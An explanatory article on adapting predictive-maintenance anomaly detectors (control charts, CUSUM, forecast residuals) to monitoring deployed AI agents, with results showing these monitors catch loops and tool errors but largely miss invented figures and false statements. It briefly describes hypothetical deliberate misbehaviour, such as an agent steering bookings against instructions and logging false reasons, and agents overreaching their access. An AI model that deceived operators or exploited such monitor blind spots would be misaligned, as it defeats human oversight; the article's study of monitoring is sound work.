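# Can Predictive-Maintenance Anomaly Detection Be Used to Monitor Deployed AI Agents?

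## What is predictive maintenance, and what would it mean for an AI agent?

Predictive maintenance means measuring a machine's condition while it runs and using the measurements to decide when to repair it. Factories, refineries and power stations use it on pumps, motors, turbines and other equipment whose breakdown costs money or endangers people. Much of it relies on anomaly detection, in which software builds a statistical model of a healthy machine's readings and raises an alarm when new readings deviate from it. AI agents are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling software tools. Like these machines, they run unattended for long stretches, produce a stream of records, and can fail. Researchers have begun to apply the same kinds of detectors to agents.

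### Maintaining a pump

A centrifugal pump moves liquid by spinning a bladed wheel, the impeller, on a shaft. Bearings support the shaft and reduce friction. In a ball bearing, steel balls roll between an inner ring, which turns with the shaft, and an outer ring, which stays still. Repeated load causes tiny cracks beneath the surface of the rings. When the cracks reach the surface, metal flakes away and leaves a pit, which grows until the bearing fails and the pump stops.

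An owner who does nothing until a pump fails is practising reactive maintenance. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States compares this approach with the alternatives in its 2021 guide *Maintenance Approaches*. Running a pump to failure looks cheap because the owner pays nothing until something breaks. The repair bill then tends to be larger, because a failing bearing can wreck the parts around it and may fail at night, when repair means overtime.

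In preventive maintenance, technicians replace a bearing on a fixed schedule, whatever its condition. The schedule is usually based on the bathtub curve, in which failures are common just after installation, rare during the working life, and common again once parts wear out. Scheduled work prevents many breakdowns, but technicians also replace many healthy parts and sometimes damage a sound machine by opening it. PNNL compares this to changing a car's oil. Most drivers change it every 3,000 to 5,000 miles without checking its condition, but a driver who had the oil analysed might be able to go 10,000.

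Analysing the oil is the predictive approach. *Prognostics and Health Management of Industrial Assets* (Biggio and Kastanis, 2020) also distinguishes condition-based maintenance, where the owner repairs the machine as soon as a defect shows, from predictive maintenance in the strict sense, where the owner estimates how long the defective part will last and schedules the repair for a convenient date before then. Many engineers use the two terms interchangeably.

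PNNL estimates that preventive maintenance saves 12% to 18% over reactive maintenance, and that predictive maintenance saves a further 8% to 12%. Yet a survey by NIST, the US standards institute, found that American manufacturers' maintenance was on average 45.7% reactive, 31.8% preventive and only 17.3% predictive.

Suppose the pump's owner decides to monitor the bearing. A technician attaches an accelerometer, a sensor that measures vibration, to the bearing's housing. While the bearing is still undamaged, the system records how strongly the pump vibrates and at which frequencies. Software then compares every new reading with this baseline. When a pit forms, each ball that rolls over it strikes the edge, adding vibration that the baseline does not contain. Once the deviation passes a threshold, the software raises an alarm. The owner orders a new bearing and fits it during the next planned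 stop.

The pattern of the strikes also helps to locate the damage. Abdul Halim, Abu Bakar and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Maintenance of a Centrifugal Pump Using Vibration Analysis*, examined a 450-kilowatt pump whose shaft turned 989 times a minute. From the bearing's dimensions, they calculated that balls would strike a pit on the inner ring 4.92 times per turn of the shaft, and a pit on the outer ring 3.08 times. The strongest vibration along the shaft came at about 25 times the shaft's speed, close to five times 4.92, which pointed to the inner ring. Taking the bearing apart revealed a pit and flaking metal there. This is good evidence that vibration can identify a fault, but it doesn't show how early, because they took their reading when the damage was already advanced and had no earlier readings from the same bearing to compare it with.

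An alarm is also worth little if nobody acts on it. In 2007 the trade magazine Pumps & Systems described a pump at a South American refinery that had carried an automatic monitor for four months. The monitor took vibration readings at six points every 25 seconds. It logged its first advisory alerts on July 7, 2006. Early on July 12 it logged a bearing problem, and by noon it had raised the pump to its most severe category. The pump ran for another four days before the bearing seized. Operators had missed the alerts among those from many other devices. (The bearing had not worn out in the usual way: oil had stopped reaching it, possibly because a knob had shifted.)

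### Detecting, diagnosing and predicting

Maintenance engineers distinguish three jobs that are often lumped together as "monitoring." Detection means determining that something has changed. Diagnosis means identifying the fault, such as a pit on the inner ring. Prognosis means estimating the machine's remaining useful life, which for the pump might be three more weeks of safe running.

Each job needs different data. Detection can work with healthy data alone, which Biggio and Kastanis note are far more abundant than faulty data, since a machine can break in many ways and each is rare. A detector fitted only to healthy data is called a one-class detector. Diagnosis needs past examples of each fault, so that the software can match a new reading to one of them. To predict remaining life, engineers need data on how damage progresses, ideally from machines that ran to failure. Owners seldom let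 machines run that long, so such records are scarce. Olesen and Shaker (2020), in *Predictive Maintenance for Pump Systems and Thermal Power Plants*, found that most research on pumps stops at detection and diagnosis.

An anomaly is not necessarily a fault. If the plant starts running its pump at a new speed, the vibration will change, and a detector may well raise an alarm even though the pump is healthy. This happens because the baseline contains no readings from the pump at that speed.

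An invented example shows how engineers score a detector. A plant has 100 pumps, 10 of which have damaged bearings. The detector flags 8 of the damaged pumps and 9 of the 90 healthy ones.

- The **detection rate**, the share of damaged pumps that the detector flags, is 80%.
- The **false-alarm rate**, the share of healthy pumps that it flags, is 10%.
- The **precision**, the share of alarms that are right, is 8 out of 17, or 47%.

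All of these figures change when the engineer changes the threshold. Researchers therefore often also report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not depend on any one threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen damaged pump a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every damaged pump above every healthy pump has an AUROC of 1.0. A detector with a high AUROC ranks pumps well, but it may still raise more false alarms than the plant can tolerate at any useful threshold.

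### What happens in an agent run

An agent consists of a language model and a harness, the ordinary software that passes text to the model and carries out the instructions in its output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, stresses in its testing guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) that testing an agent means testing the two together.

Suppose a customer tells a flight-booking agent that she has to be in Lisbon by Friday morning. The harness sends her request to the model, along with a description of the available tools (a flight search, a booking form and a payment service). The model writes some reasoning and then a tool call to search for flights to Lisbon on Thursday evening. The harness runs the search, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model, which writes the next step. If the payment service returns an error, the model might try again.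 The loop continues until the model writes a final answer instead of a tool call. One attempt, from instruction to final answer, is a run, also called a trajectory or an episode.

An agent's final answer can differ from the real result. As Anthropic points out, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the database is like taking the bearing apart to inspect it.

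An agent's telemetry is mostly a log, rather than readings such as a pump's vibration and temperature. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for software records, has a draft standard for what such a log should contain, called *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. It has fields for the model's name, the type of any error, the reason the model stopped writing, and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) the model read and wrote. OpenTelemetry's conventions also have fields for the arguments and result of each tool call. The log includes the full text of the messages only if an operator chooses to record it.

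A detector takes numbers as input, so the agent's log has to be converted. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a system whose basic version turns each step of a run into 43 numbers. Thirty-two encode the step's text. Four summarise the model's token probabilities. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next token, and a string of improbable choices suggests that the model was uncertain. The remaining seven numbers describe the action, including its type, its duration, the output length and whether an error occurred. The healthy baseline is then a collection of runs that went well, rather than one pump's earlier readings.

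Two other records are more closely tied to how the model chooses an action. One is its written reasoning, the text it produces before a tool call. A person can read this text, but it may not match the computation that led to the action. The other is its activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text, which are the closest equivalent to a sensor inside a machine.

Access to these signals depends on who runs the model. A company that builds an agent on a commercial interface runs the harness itself, so it can log every tool call, result, error and delay. It sees only the token probabilities and written reasoning that the provider returns, and it usually can't see activations, because those exist only on the provider's computers. The provider could record activations, as could anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights (the learned numbers that make up the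 model). But the provider may be unable to see the airline's database, and so can't check whether the reservation exists.

Dubey accepts that activations work better than telemetry for anyone with access to the model's weights, but argues that for everyone else the choice is "telemetry versus nothing". The missing token probabilities may matter less than expected, since removing them from the main detector on four sets of runs did not change its AUROC. The detector did need structured tool results.

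The research questions of detection and diagnosis apply to agents almost unchanged. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes a benchmark of 275 runs on five agent systems, in which the researchers planted faults such as failing tools, long delays, corrupted tool results and bypassed safety checks. They paired faulty runs with fault-free runs on the same input. A detector has to recognise from the telemetry that a run is faulty, name the fault, and find the component that contains it. The benchmark does not include estimating remaining useful life.

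Using agents to maintain machines, the subject of Di Maggio (2025), in *Toward Autonomous LLM-Based AI Agents for Predictive Maintenance*, is a different matter.

### What an alarm might be about

An alert that an agent is behaving abnormally is less informative than an alert that a bearing is failing, because at least three quite different things could cause the agent's behavior.

**Ordinary task failure** means that the agent does not do its job but causes little other harm. For example, the booking agent repeats the same search until its budget runs out, or it books the wrong Friday. Most of the failures Dubey studied are of this kind: loops, chains of tool errors, drift away from the goal, and corrupted content that the agent accepts as true.

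An **unsafe error** does unintended damage beyond the task. For example, an agent might cancel another passenger's ticket while clearing up a duplicate booking, or send a passport scan to the wrong address. These errors can occur even in runs where the customer gets the flight she asked for. Dubey also tested detectors on runs that other researchers had labelled safe or unsafe. In some of the unsafe runs, agents acted with more access than the task required or relied on tool results without checking them.

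**Deliberate misbehaviour** means that the agent chooses its actions to serve a goal its operator would reject, which may include hiding what it does. For example, the booking agent might steer customers to one airline against its instructions and write false reasons in its log. "Deliberate" here means that the actions are organised around a goal, and does not imply that the agent is conscious.

The distinction matters for monitoring because the three differ in how often they occur and how an operator should respond. Ordinary failures are common enough for an operator to collect many examples, and rerunning the task may be enough to fix them. An operator may never have seen a confirmed case of deliberate misbehaviour, and rerunning the agent without investigating would be a poor response to one. The categories are sometimes hard to tell apart. A false report of a completed booking could be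 a mistake or a lie, and the log might look the same in both cases.

Some odd runs are not faults at all. Anthropic recounts how an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test. The test marked the run as a failure, although the solution was better for the customer than the one the test's designers had in mind. This resembles the example of the pump running at a new speed, except that people can disagree about whether the agent's run was healthy.

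### Four conditions behind machine monitoring

Monitoring works on the pump because of the quality of the software and because of certain facts about pumps, four of which matter most.

| Condition | In the pump | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Faults develop gradually | A pit grows while the pump still runs | The alarm comes too late for a planned repair |
| Failures are frequent enough to learn from, and alarms are affordable | Many plants use similar bearings, and a needless inspection costs some labour | Engineers cannot test the detector, or staff stop answering it |
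| Healthy behaviour is stable | The same pump does much the same work next month | The baseline goes out of date and healthy readings set off alarms |
| The machine does not respond to the monitor | A bearing cannot alter its vibration to avoid an alarm | Readings stop being reliable evidence of condition |

Real machines meet the first three conditions only in part. Olesen and Shaker point out that some batteries lose capacity slowly for most of their lives and then drop suddenly. At the refinery, the monitor's health score for the pump fell from about 60 out of 100 to zero in the last ten minutes, after days of warnings. Faults of any one type can be so rare at a single plant that engineers borrow data from laboratories or other machines. Olesen and Shaker also criticise the common assumption that the monitored system is static. Pumps change speed with demand, and the model may need updating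 each time a part is replaced. Engineers have workable but imperfect answers to these problems. They have never needed one for the last condition, because a bearing wears the same way whether or not its housing has an accelerometer on it.

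## How do machine fault detectors work, and how are they fitted to an agent?

A fault detector is a rule for deciding when a new reading is too far from the baseline. Engineers have devised many such rules since the 1920s for different kinds of change. Some detect a single extreme reading, and others detect a slight change that persists or two sensors whose readings stop moving together. The rules described here are all one-class detectors, so an operator can fit them to a pump or an agent without having seen it fail.

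### Checking each reading against fixed limits

The oldest of these rules is the control chart that Walter Shewhart devised at Bell Labs in the 1920s. An engineer calculates the mean μ of the healthy readings and their standard deviation σ, which measures how widely they scatter around the mean. A new reading x sets off the alarm when it lies more than three standard deviations from the mean:

|x − μ| > 3σ

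The engineer can choose a multiple other than three. If healthy readings follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), 99.73% of them fall inside the three-sigma limits, so the chart raises a false alarm about once in 370 readings. Two-sigma limits catch smaller changes but raise a false alarm about once in 22 readings.

A Shewhart chart detects large jumps almost at once but is poor at detecting small ones. Lawson's textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* demonstrates this with 15 simulated readings, which could be a pump's vibration in arbitrary units. The first seven come from a healthy process with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, so the limits are 35 and 65. The mean then rises by about 1.3 standard deviations and stays there. The last eight readings all lie between 55 and 61, below the upper limit. The highest of the 15 readings, 60.7, came before the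 change, so no limit on single readings could have separated the faulty ones from the healthy ones. The evidence of a fault is that eight readings in a row were well above 50. Engineers can add rules to a Shewhart chart to detect such streaks, but Lawson warns that these rules also make false alarms much more frequent.

### Adding up small deviations

The statistician E. S. Page introduced a better method for small, lasting changes in 1954. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The engineer first expresses each reading as a number of standard deviations from the mean, z = (x − μ)/σ, and then keeps a running total S, which starts at zero:

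Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ > h

*Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university lectures, explains why the formula is more complicated than a simple sum. A simple sum of healthy deviations wanders further from zero by chance. Subtracting a constant k at every step pulls the total back down while the machine is healthy. Resetting negative totals to zero prevents a long healthy period from building up a deficit that a later fault would have to overcome. The best k is half the shift the engineer wants to detect, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation. This version detects increases, so engineers usually run a mirror-image sum alongside it to detect decreases.

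Here is the calculation for some of Lawson's readings, with k = 0.5. The mean rises just before reading 8.

| Reading | Value x | Deviation z | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.7 | 2.14 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −0.95 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 49.8 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |

With h = 4, the alarm comes at reading 10, the third after the change. The high value at reading 4 raised the total to 2.13, but the ordinary readings after it brought it back almost to zero.

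A delay of three readings is shorter than usual. For a shift of one standard deviation, with k = 0.5 and h = 4, the average delay is 8.4 readings, according to a table published by the statistical software company SAS. Each reading adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 to the total on average, so the total needs about eight readings to reach 4. A Shewhart chart with only an upper limit, set at three standard deviations, takes 44 readings on average to detect the same shift, because each reading after the shift has a 2.3% chance of crossing the limit.

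This comparison slightly favors CUSUM, because at h = 4 it raises a false alarm about once in 335 healthy readings, compared with once in 741 for the one-sided Shewhart chart. But at h = 5, CUSUM raises a false alarm only once in 931 healthy readings and still detects the shift after 10.4 readings. In SAS's table, raising h from 4 to 5 or from 5 to 6 adds about two readings of delay and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer.

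CUSUM's advantage disappears when the shift is large. Lawson calculated the average number of readings before an alarm for charts that watch for both increases and decreases, with k = 0.5 and h = 5 for CUSUM:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM | CUSUM with a head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (healthy) | 370 | 465 | 430 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
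| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Many plants therefore run both charts on the same readings. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) describes a small, lasting change in escalator maintenance records, where the time between faults and the time needed for repairs had both become shorter. An adaptive CUSUM chart reached the alarm threshold by the 16th record, even when that threshold was strict. A Shewhart chart never raised an alarm, even at a threshold loose enough to produce a false alarm every 50 records. The adaptive chart's designers made this comparison themselves and on a single data set, but the result agrees with the theory.

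Statisticians have also applied CUSUM to machine learning models. In *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) use it to monitor a neural network that estimates the probability that a picture contains a vehicle. Their chart raises an alarm when those probabilities stop matching how often vehicles appear. It needs only the predictions and the outcomes, so it would work on a model whose activations the operator can't see.

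Unlike a pump, an agent may finish its run before the CUSUM total has had time to grow. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Gonzalez, Stoica and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build deployed agents and found that 68% of the agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened. Suppose an agent's readings shift by one standard deviation from the first step of a ten-step run. CUSUM with h = 4 would raise the alarm around step 8 on average, leaving about two steps. The one-sided Shewhart chart would have about a one in five chance of raising an alarm during the run. If the shift began at step 5, the run would usually end before CUSUM raised the alarm.

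These figures apply to subtle faults. If healthy runs almost never contain a tool error, a single error may lie many standard deviations from the mean, and either chart would detect it within a step or two.

The table's last column suggests a partial remedy, which is to start the total at h/2 instead of zero. Engineers sometimes do this when they restart a repaired machine, in case the repair didn't work. It cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4 and makes false alarms only slightly more frequent. The same adjustment would be easy to make for an agent, because every run is a fresh start. But it would help only with faults present from the start of a run, because each healthy step removes about 0.5 of the head start.

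### Watching several sensors together

Each chart so far tracks one measurement, but a pump has several sensors, and Dubey's basic system describes each agent step with 43 numbers. Drawing a separate chart for each number would multiply the false alarms and miss faults that show only in the relationship between two measurements.

Suppose that a pump's flow and its motor current normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One day the current is 1.5 standard deviations above its mean and the flow is 1.5 below. Neither reading is unusual alone. Together they are very strange, since the motor is working harder to move less liquid. The Mahalanobis distance D measures how unusual the combination is:

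D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the list of current readings, μ is the list of their healthy means, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each measurement varies and how each pair varies together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ shrinks deviations that follow the usual pattern and magnifies those that break it. For the pump with high current and low flow, D is 6.7. If both readings had been 1.5 standard deviations above their means, D would have been only 1.5. For two normally distributed sensors, a threshold of about 3.4 gives the same false-alarm rate as a three-sigma chart.

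The same approach could extend from pumps to agents. An agent normally takes longer to write a longer output, so a long delay followed by a very short output might point to a stalled tool, even if the delay and the output length are each within their usual range.

The method needs a lot of healthy data. For 43 measurements, the covariance matrix contains 946 separate values to estimate. If the baseline is small, some of these estimates will be badly wrong, and the distance may then magnify meaningless differences. The Mahalanobis distance also treats each step alone, like a Shewhart chart, so it reacts quickly but is weak at detecting slight changes that persist.

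### Forecasting the next reading

The standard CUSUM and Shewhart charts assume that each healthy reading is independent of the one before, but real readings often aren't. A pump that is running hot now will probably still be hot in a minute, so a chance rise lasts for several readings and looks like a fault. Bourazas calculates that a CUSUM set to give one false alarm in 200 readings gives one in 38 when half of each deviation carries over to the next reading.

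The same problem affects language models. In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that operators should monitor deployed models with the statistical methods that factories use for production processes. But Xie points out that successive interactions depend on each other, because users adapt their prompts to earlier responses and tools feed results into later responses. The dependence is even more obvious within an agent's run, because the harness sends the text of earlier steps back to the model at each new step.

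The usual remedy is to forecast each reading and monitor the errors. An engineer fits a forecasting model to healthy data, and for each new reading subtracts the forecast f from the actual value:

eₜ = xₜ − fₜ, with an alarm when |eₜ| is large compared with the errors on healthy data

The error e is called a residual. If the forecast captures how healthy readings depend on each other, the residuals are roughly independent, and the engineer can put them into a Shewhart chart or a CUSUM. A forecast can also use other information, such as the pump's speed. It can then predict more vibration when the pump runs faster, which prevents some of the false alarms that a change of speed would otherwise cause.

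Forecasting can also miss a fault that grows slowly. Each reading is close to the last, so a model that relies on recent readings will predict the damaged machine almost as well as it predicted the healthy one. Adding up the residuals with CUSUM helps if the forecasts are always slightly wrong in the same direction, but it may not help enough. In Dubey's tests, every monitor of this type missed slow drift away from the goal.

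Two other one-class detectors are common in maintenance. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to isolate each reading. Unusual readings take fewer splits. An autoencoder is a neural network trained only on healthy readings to compress them into fewer numbers and then reconstruct them, so a large reconstruction error on a new reading suggests a fault.

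### Building a monitor for an agent's run

Dubey's main monitor combines a forecast with CUSUM. It treats each step of a run as one reading, with separate channels for the text, uncertainty and action numbers.

Most systems turn text into numbers with a neural network that gives similar numbers to passages with similar meanings. Dubey's monitor instead cuts the text into overlapping three-character pieces ("fli", "lig", "igh") and uses a fixed formula to assign each piece to one of 32 positions. This takes almost no computation and needs no second model, but it captures spelling rather than meaning, so "flight" and "plane" look unrelated. A later version of the monitor also includes the text of tool results, so that a corrupted result can affect the numbers.

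For each channel, the monitor then forecasts the next step with an echo-state network. This is a neural network with a memory, in which the connections that maintain the memory are random and never change. The memory r is a list of numbers that the network updates at each step:

rₜ = (1 − α)rₜ₋₁ + α tanh(W rₜ₋₁ + V xₜ)

The matrices W and V hold the random connections, α sets how quickly old information fades, and the function tanh keeps each value between −1 and 1. The forecast for the next step is a weighted sum of the memory, the current step and a constant. Dubey fits only these weights, using a form of linear regression on healthy runs. This took 1.7 seconds, compared with 68 seconds to train a GRU, a more conventional network with a memory.

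When the next step arrives, the monitor compares it with the forecast. It divides each error by the typical size of that error on healthy runs that it did not use for fitting, squares the result, and keeps the largest value in the channel. Averaging this value over several networks with different random connections gives a surprise score q. The monitor then puts the score, rescaled to a z-value, into the CUSUM formula from the pump:

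Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + z(qₜ) − κ)

The constant κ has the same function as k. The monitor keeps a separate total for each of the three channels and raises an alarm when the largest total crosses the threshold.

Suppose the flight-booking agent starts repeating its search. A search usually leads to a booking in healthy runs, so the forecast for the action channel is wrong at each repetition. The numbers below are invented, with κ = 0.5 and a threshold of 6.

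| Step | What the agent does | Action surprise z | Action total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the request | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | Searches for flights | −0.6 | 0 |
| 3 | Repeats the search | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 4 | Repeats the search | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 5 | Repeats the search | 2.9 | 7.1 |

The alarm comes at step 5. The model may be quite confident each time it writes the repeated search, in which case the uncertainty total stays near zero. If that total was 0 and the text total was 0.9, the three totals would average only 2.7, which is too low to trigger an alarm. This is why Dubey uses the largest total. A change confined to the four uncertainty numbers would be even harder to detect in an average over all 43.

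Dubey's method differs most from the textbook method in how it sets the threshold. SAS's table gives the average number of readings between false alarms, which makes sense for a pump that runs for months. Dubey instead chooses the share of healthy runs that the monitor may flag, such as 5%. The monitor scores healthy validation runs and records the highest total each one reaches. For a 5% limit, the threshold is the value that 95% of those peaks stay below.

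This method does not require the scores to follow a bell curve, and they are far from one. Squaring the errors exaggerates the large ones, and the totals in Dubey's real runs spanned twelve orders of magnitude. The method does need enough healthy runs, and they must resemble the runs that will be monitored later. Dubey treats 15 healthy runs as the minimum for a baseline. With only 15, a 5% threshold depends almost entirely on the one or two highest peaks, so the real false-alarm rate could be very different from 5%.

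The echo-state network is probably the least important part of the design. When Dubey gave the GRU the same separate totals and the same rule of using the largest one, the GRU outperformed the echo-state network on simulated data. The main benefit of the echo-state network is that it takes little compute to refit when the agent changes. The monitor converts a step to numbers and scores it in less than a millisecond, whereas asking a second language model to review each step takes at least one more model call.

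Dubey's results are also consistent with the arithmetic of the charts. The monitor's advantage over a simple Mahalanobis distance was small in runs that ended within three steps of the fault's onset, and largest in runs that continued for nine or more steps. Since an operator can't know in advance how long a fault will last, Dubey built a hybrid that combines the two scores.

### Charting an agent over many runs

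Agent runs are short, but an operator can build a longer chart by having each point summarize many runs, such as the average number of tool calls per run in the past hour. This chart can continue for months, as a pump's does. It is good for detecting that an agent has changed, perhaps after a model update, but it usually can't help the operator save an individual run.

In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) apply a Shewhart chart to a simulated group of five agents that learn from each other. They represent how the agents would answer 50 questions at each point in time, measure how much the answers differ between times, and reduce the differences to a single number. They then use Shewhart's arithmetic to draw bands at two and three standard deviations around the mean of earlier values. Bands based on an early period soon went out of date as the agents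 learned.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, gives its customers similar instructions for real agents. *Establish proactive anomaly detection for agent cost patterns* recommends collecting two to four weeks of baseline data, then setting warnings at two standard deviations and critical alerts at three. The measurements include tokens per session, tool-call frequency, and cost per completed task. A companion page, *Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, recommends the same baseline period for behavioural measures such as which tools an agent chooses and how often it hands a task to a person, but does not specify thresholds in standard deviations.

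These limits come almost unchanged from factories, where engineers have long drawn warning lines at two sigma and action lines at three. The method for setting the centre of the band is newer. CloudWatch, the monitoring service that the guidance recommends, learns hourly, daily and weekly patterns, according to AWS's documentation, so it need not flag a busy Monday morning as a fault. The band is therefore closer to a chart of forecast errors than to a fixed pair of limits. CloudWatch trains on at most two weeks of data, even if the customer has collected more.

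The guidance doesn't report how many faults these settings catch or how many false alarms they cause. The usual false-alarm rates, one in 22 at two sigma and one in 370 at three, hold only if the healthy values follow a normal distribution. If the distribution is unknown, the rates could be as high as 25% at two sigma and 11% at three. Franck and colleagues note that engineers often assume a normal distribution when they design a CUSUM as well, although versions exist for many other distributions.

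Token counts per session are unlikely to be normally distributed, because they can't fall below zero and an occasional long session can use many times the average. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which short sessions are common and long ones increasingly rare, the standard deviation equals the mean. The upper three-sigma limit is then four times the mean, and about one healthy session in 55 would exceed it, compared with one in 741 under a normal distribution. The lower limit would be negative, so an agent that stopped after a few words would never set off an alarm.

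Averaging brings the data closer to a bell curve if the sessions are largely independent, but it also hides individual failures. If an agent handles 500 sessions in an hour and one uses five times the usual number of tokens, the hourly average rises by only 0.8%. AWS's guidance partly covers this case with alerts at fixed multiples, such as when a reasoning loop uses five times the session average or tool calls reach three times their normal rate. These are rules of thumb, and they too will produce more false alarms for an agent whose healthy sessions vary widely.

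An operator can test the two-sigma limits on the baseline. Two weeks of hourly values make 336 readings, of which about 15 should fall outside the limits if the data are normal. If 40 do, the data are not normal. The three-sigma limits are harder to test, because fewer than one of the 336 readings should fall outside them. A two-week baseline therefore gives very little evidence of how often the critical alerts will be false.

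## How well do they catch failures in an agent's behaviour?

Statistical monitors are fairly good at catching an agent that repeats itself or hits one tool error after another, but poor at catching one that goes through its usual steps and reports something false. The most detailed evidence comes from Dubey, who tested the monitor described above and simpler detectors on 2,823 agent runs. The runs used three agent frameworks (LangGraph, AutoGen and a custom loop), three small models with downloadable weights, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. All four models are far weaker than the best now in use, which probably loop less often, so the detection rates may not carry over to newer agents.

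### Faults planted in running agents

Dubey planted most of the faults, and so knew the type of each one and the step where it began. Some disrupted the agent's behaviour: it repeated an action, met a chain of tool errors, or switched to a different goal. Others corrupted the information the agent received, by giving it a document on the wrong subject or data in a broken format. Dubey set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 5% of healthy validation runs. Detection rates varied widely across nine sets of runs, not all of which contained every fault:

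| Planted fault | Share of faulty runs detected |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| Chain of tool errors | 17% to 100% (at least 55% in seven of nine sets) |
| Abrupt change of goal | 66% to 86% in four of five sets |
| Data in a broken format | 5% to 50% |
| Wrong document | 0% to 20% |

When an agent loops, its actions differ from those the monitor predicts, but an agent that receives the wrong document still reads it, summarises it and writes an answer, which are the same steps it would take with the right one.

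Dubey then added nine measurements of the content of tool results, including whether a document shares any vocabulary with the query and whether the data format is valid. Detection of corrupted content rose from 27% to 58%, and detection of behavioural faults rose from 74% to 79%. Part of this gain was to be expected, because Dubey added the format test after seeing that the monitor missed broken formats. The new measurements did not improve detection in frameworks where the corruption never appeared in the text of the tool results.

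Runs that other researchers collected and labelled are a harder test, since Dubey had no control over their faults. On ATBench, a benchmark of safe and unsafe runs, the monitor flagged 31% of the unsafe ones. It caught 51% of the runs in which the agent used more access than it needed and 47% of those in which it relied on unchecked tool results, but only 4% of those in which it gave inaccurate information. This is the clearest sign that the monitor is much better at detecting faulty actions than false statements.

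On another outside benchmark, AFTraj-2K, the monitor had a respectable AUROC of 0.745 across 1,882 runs. But at the threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy runs, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about the same as flagging 5% of runs at random. Most of these runs ended soon after the fault began, so the CUSUM total had little time to grow.

### Why an invented figure goes unnoticed

Suppose the flight-booking agent finds an outbound flight for $212 and a return flight for $318, and tells the customer that the total is $580 instead of $530. It calls the same tools in the same order as in a healthy run. No tool returns an error, and the answer is as long and takes as much time to write as a correct one. The model may also assign a high probability to the wrong digit.

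The answer's text gives Dubey's monitor little evidence that a total is wrong. The monitor splits the text into three-character pieces, and changing one digit alters only three of them. An encoder that captures meaning would probably do no better, because a sentence with a total of $580 means almost the same as one with a total of $530. Healthy runs also contain many different totals, so no particular total is unusual. The error is a mismatch between the answer and the two prices, and the monitor never calculates how they relate.

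Dubey plotted the monitor's score for a real run that contained an invented number, and the score stayed flat. Similarly, a pump's accelerometer can show that the bearing is sound but not that the pump is moving the right chemical.

If the flight search returns a wrong but plausible price, even a careful comparison of the answer with the tool results will not reveal the error. Someone would have to check the price against an outside source, such as the airline's records.

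### Checking the answer by rule

Dubey wrote explicit checks to catch invented figures. One recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results it received. Another confirms that the agent made every tool call the task requires. Factories use similar checks, such as confirming that as much liquid leaves a pipe as enters it. These checks need no healthy baseline and no threshold.

Dubey compared them with the statistical monitor on the same runs, at two settings of the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words:

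| | Total check | Total and required-call checks | Statistical monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures caught, low temperature | 60% | 96% | 54% |
| Failures caught, high temperature | 65% | 96% | 40% |

The checks flagged no healthy runs at either temperature. The monitor flagged 11 of the 63 healthy runs (17%) at low temperature and 6 of the 38 at high temperature.

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in the low-temperature runs, so this comparison favoured them. On 120 new runs, with the checks unchanged, the total check caught 54% of failures and the two checks together caught 93%. Neither flagged any of the 64 healthy runs. The total check found all 36 arithmetic errors but only 4 of 8 hallucinated answers. There were no false alarms across the 127 healthy low-temperature runs in the two tests, so the true false-alarm rate is probably below about 2.4%.

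Another check tests whether a tool result has a form that the tool can produce. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs with corrupted content, nearly always within one step of the corruption. It also caught 44% of the loops, but none of the other planted faults.

These strong results come from tasks with a total to recalculate and a known list of required calls. The flight-booking agent's work is fairly similar, but an agent that researches a market or answers open-ended complaints may produce nothing that a simple rule can verify. Rules can also raise false alarms if they fit the tools badly. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) reports an 18% false-alarm rate on clean runs for a detector that relied only on the tools' schemas, the formal descriptions of their inputs and outputs.

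### Failures that nobody planted

Dubey also looked for natural failures by running agents 30 times at a high temperature without planting any. Eleven runs failed. The agent stopped without finishing in seven, made up a count in three, and in one blended retrieved information into an answer that its sources did not support. The statistical monitors caught one of the three invented counts. Their AUROC within this set was between 0.31 and 0.42, worse than guessing.

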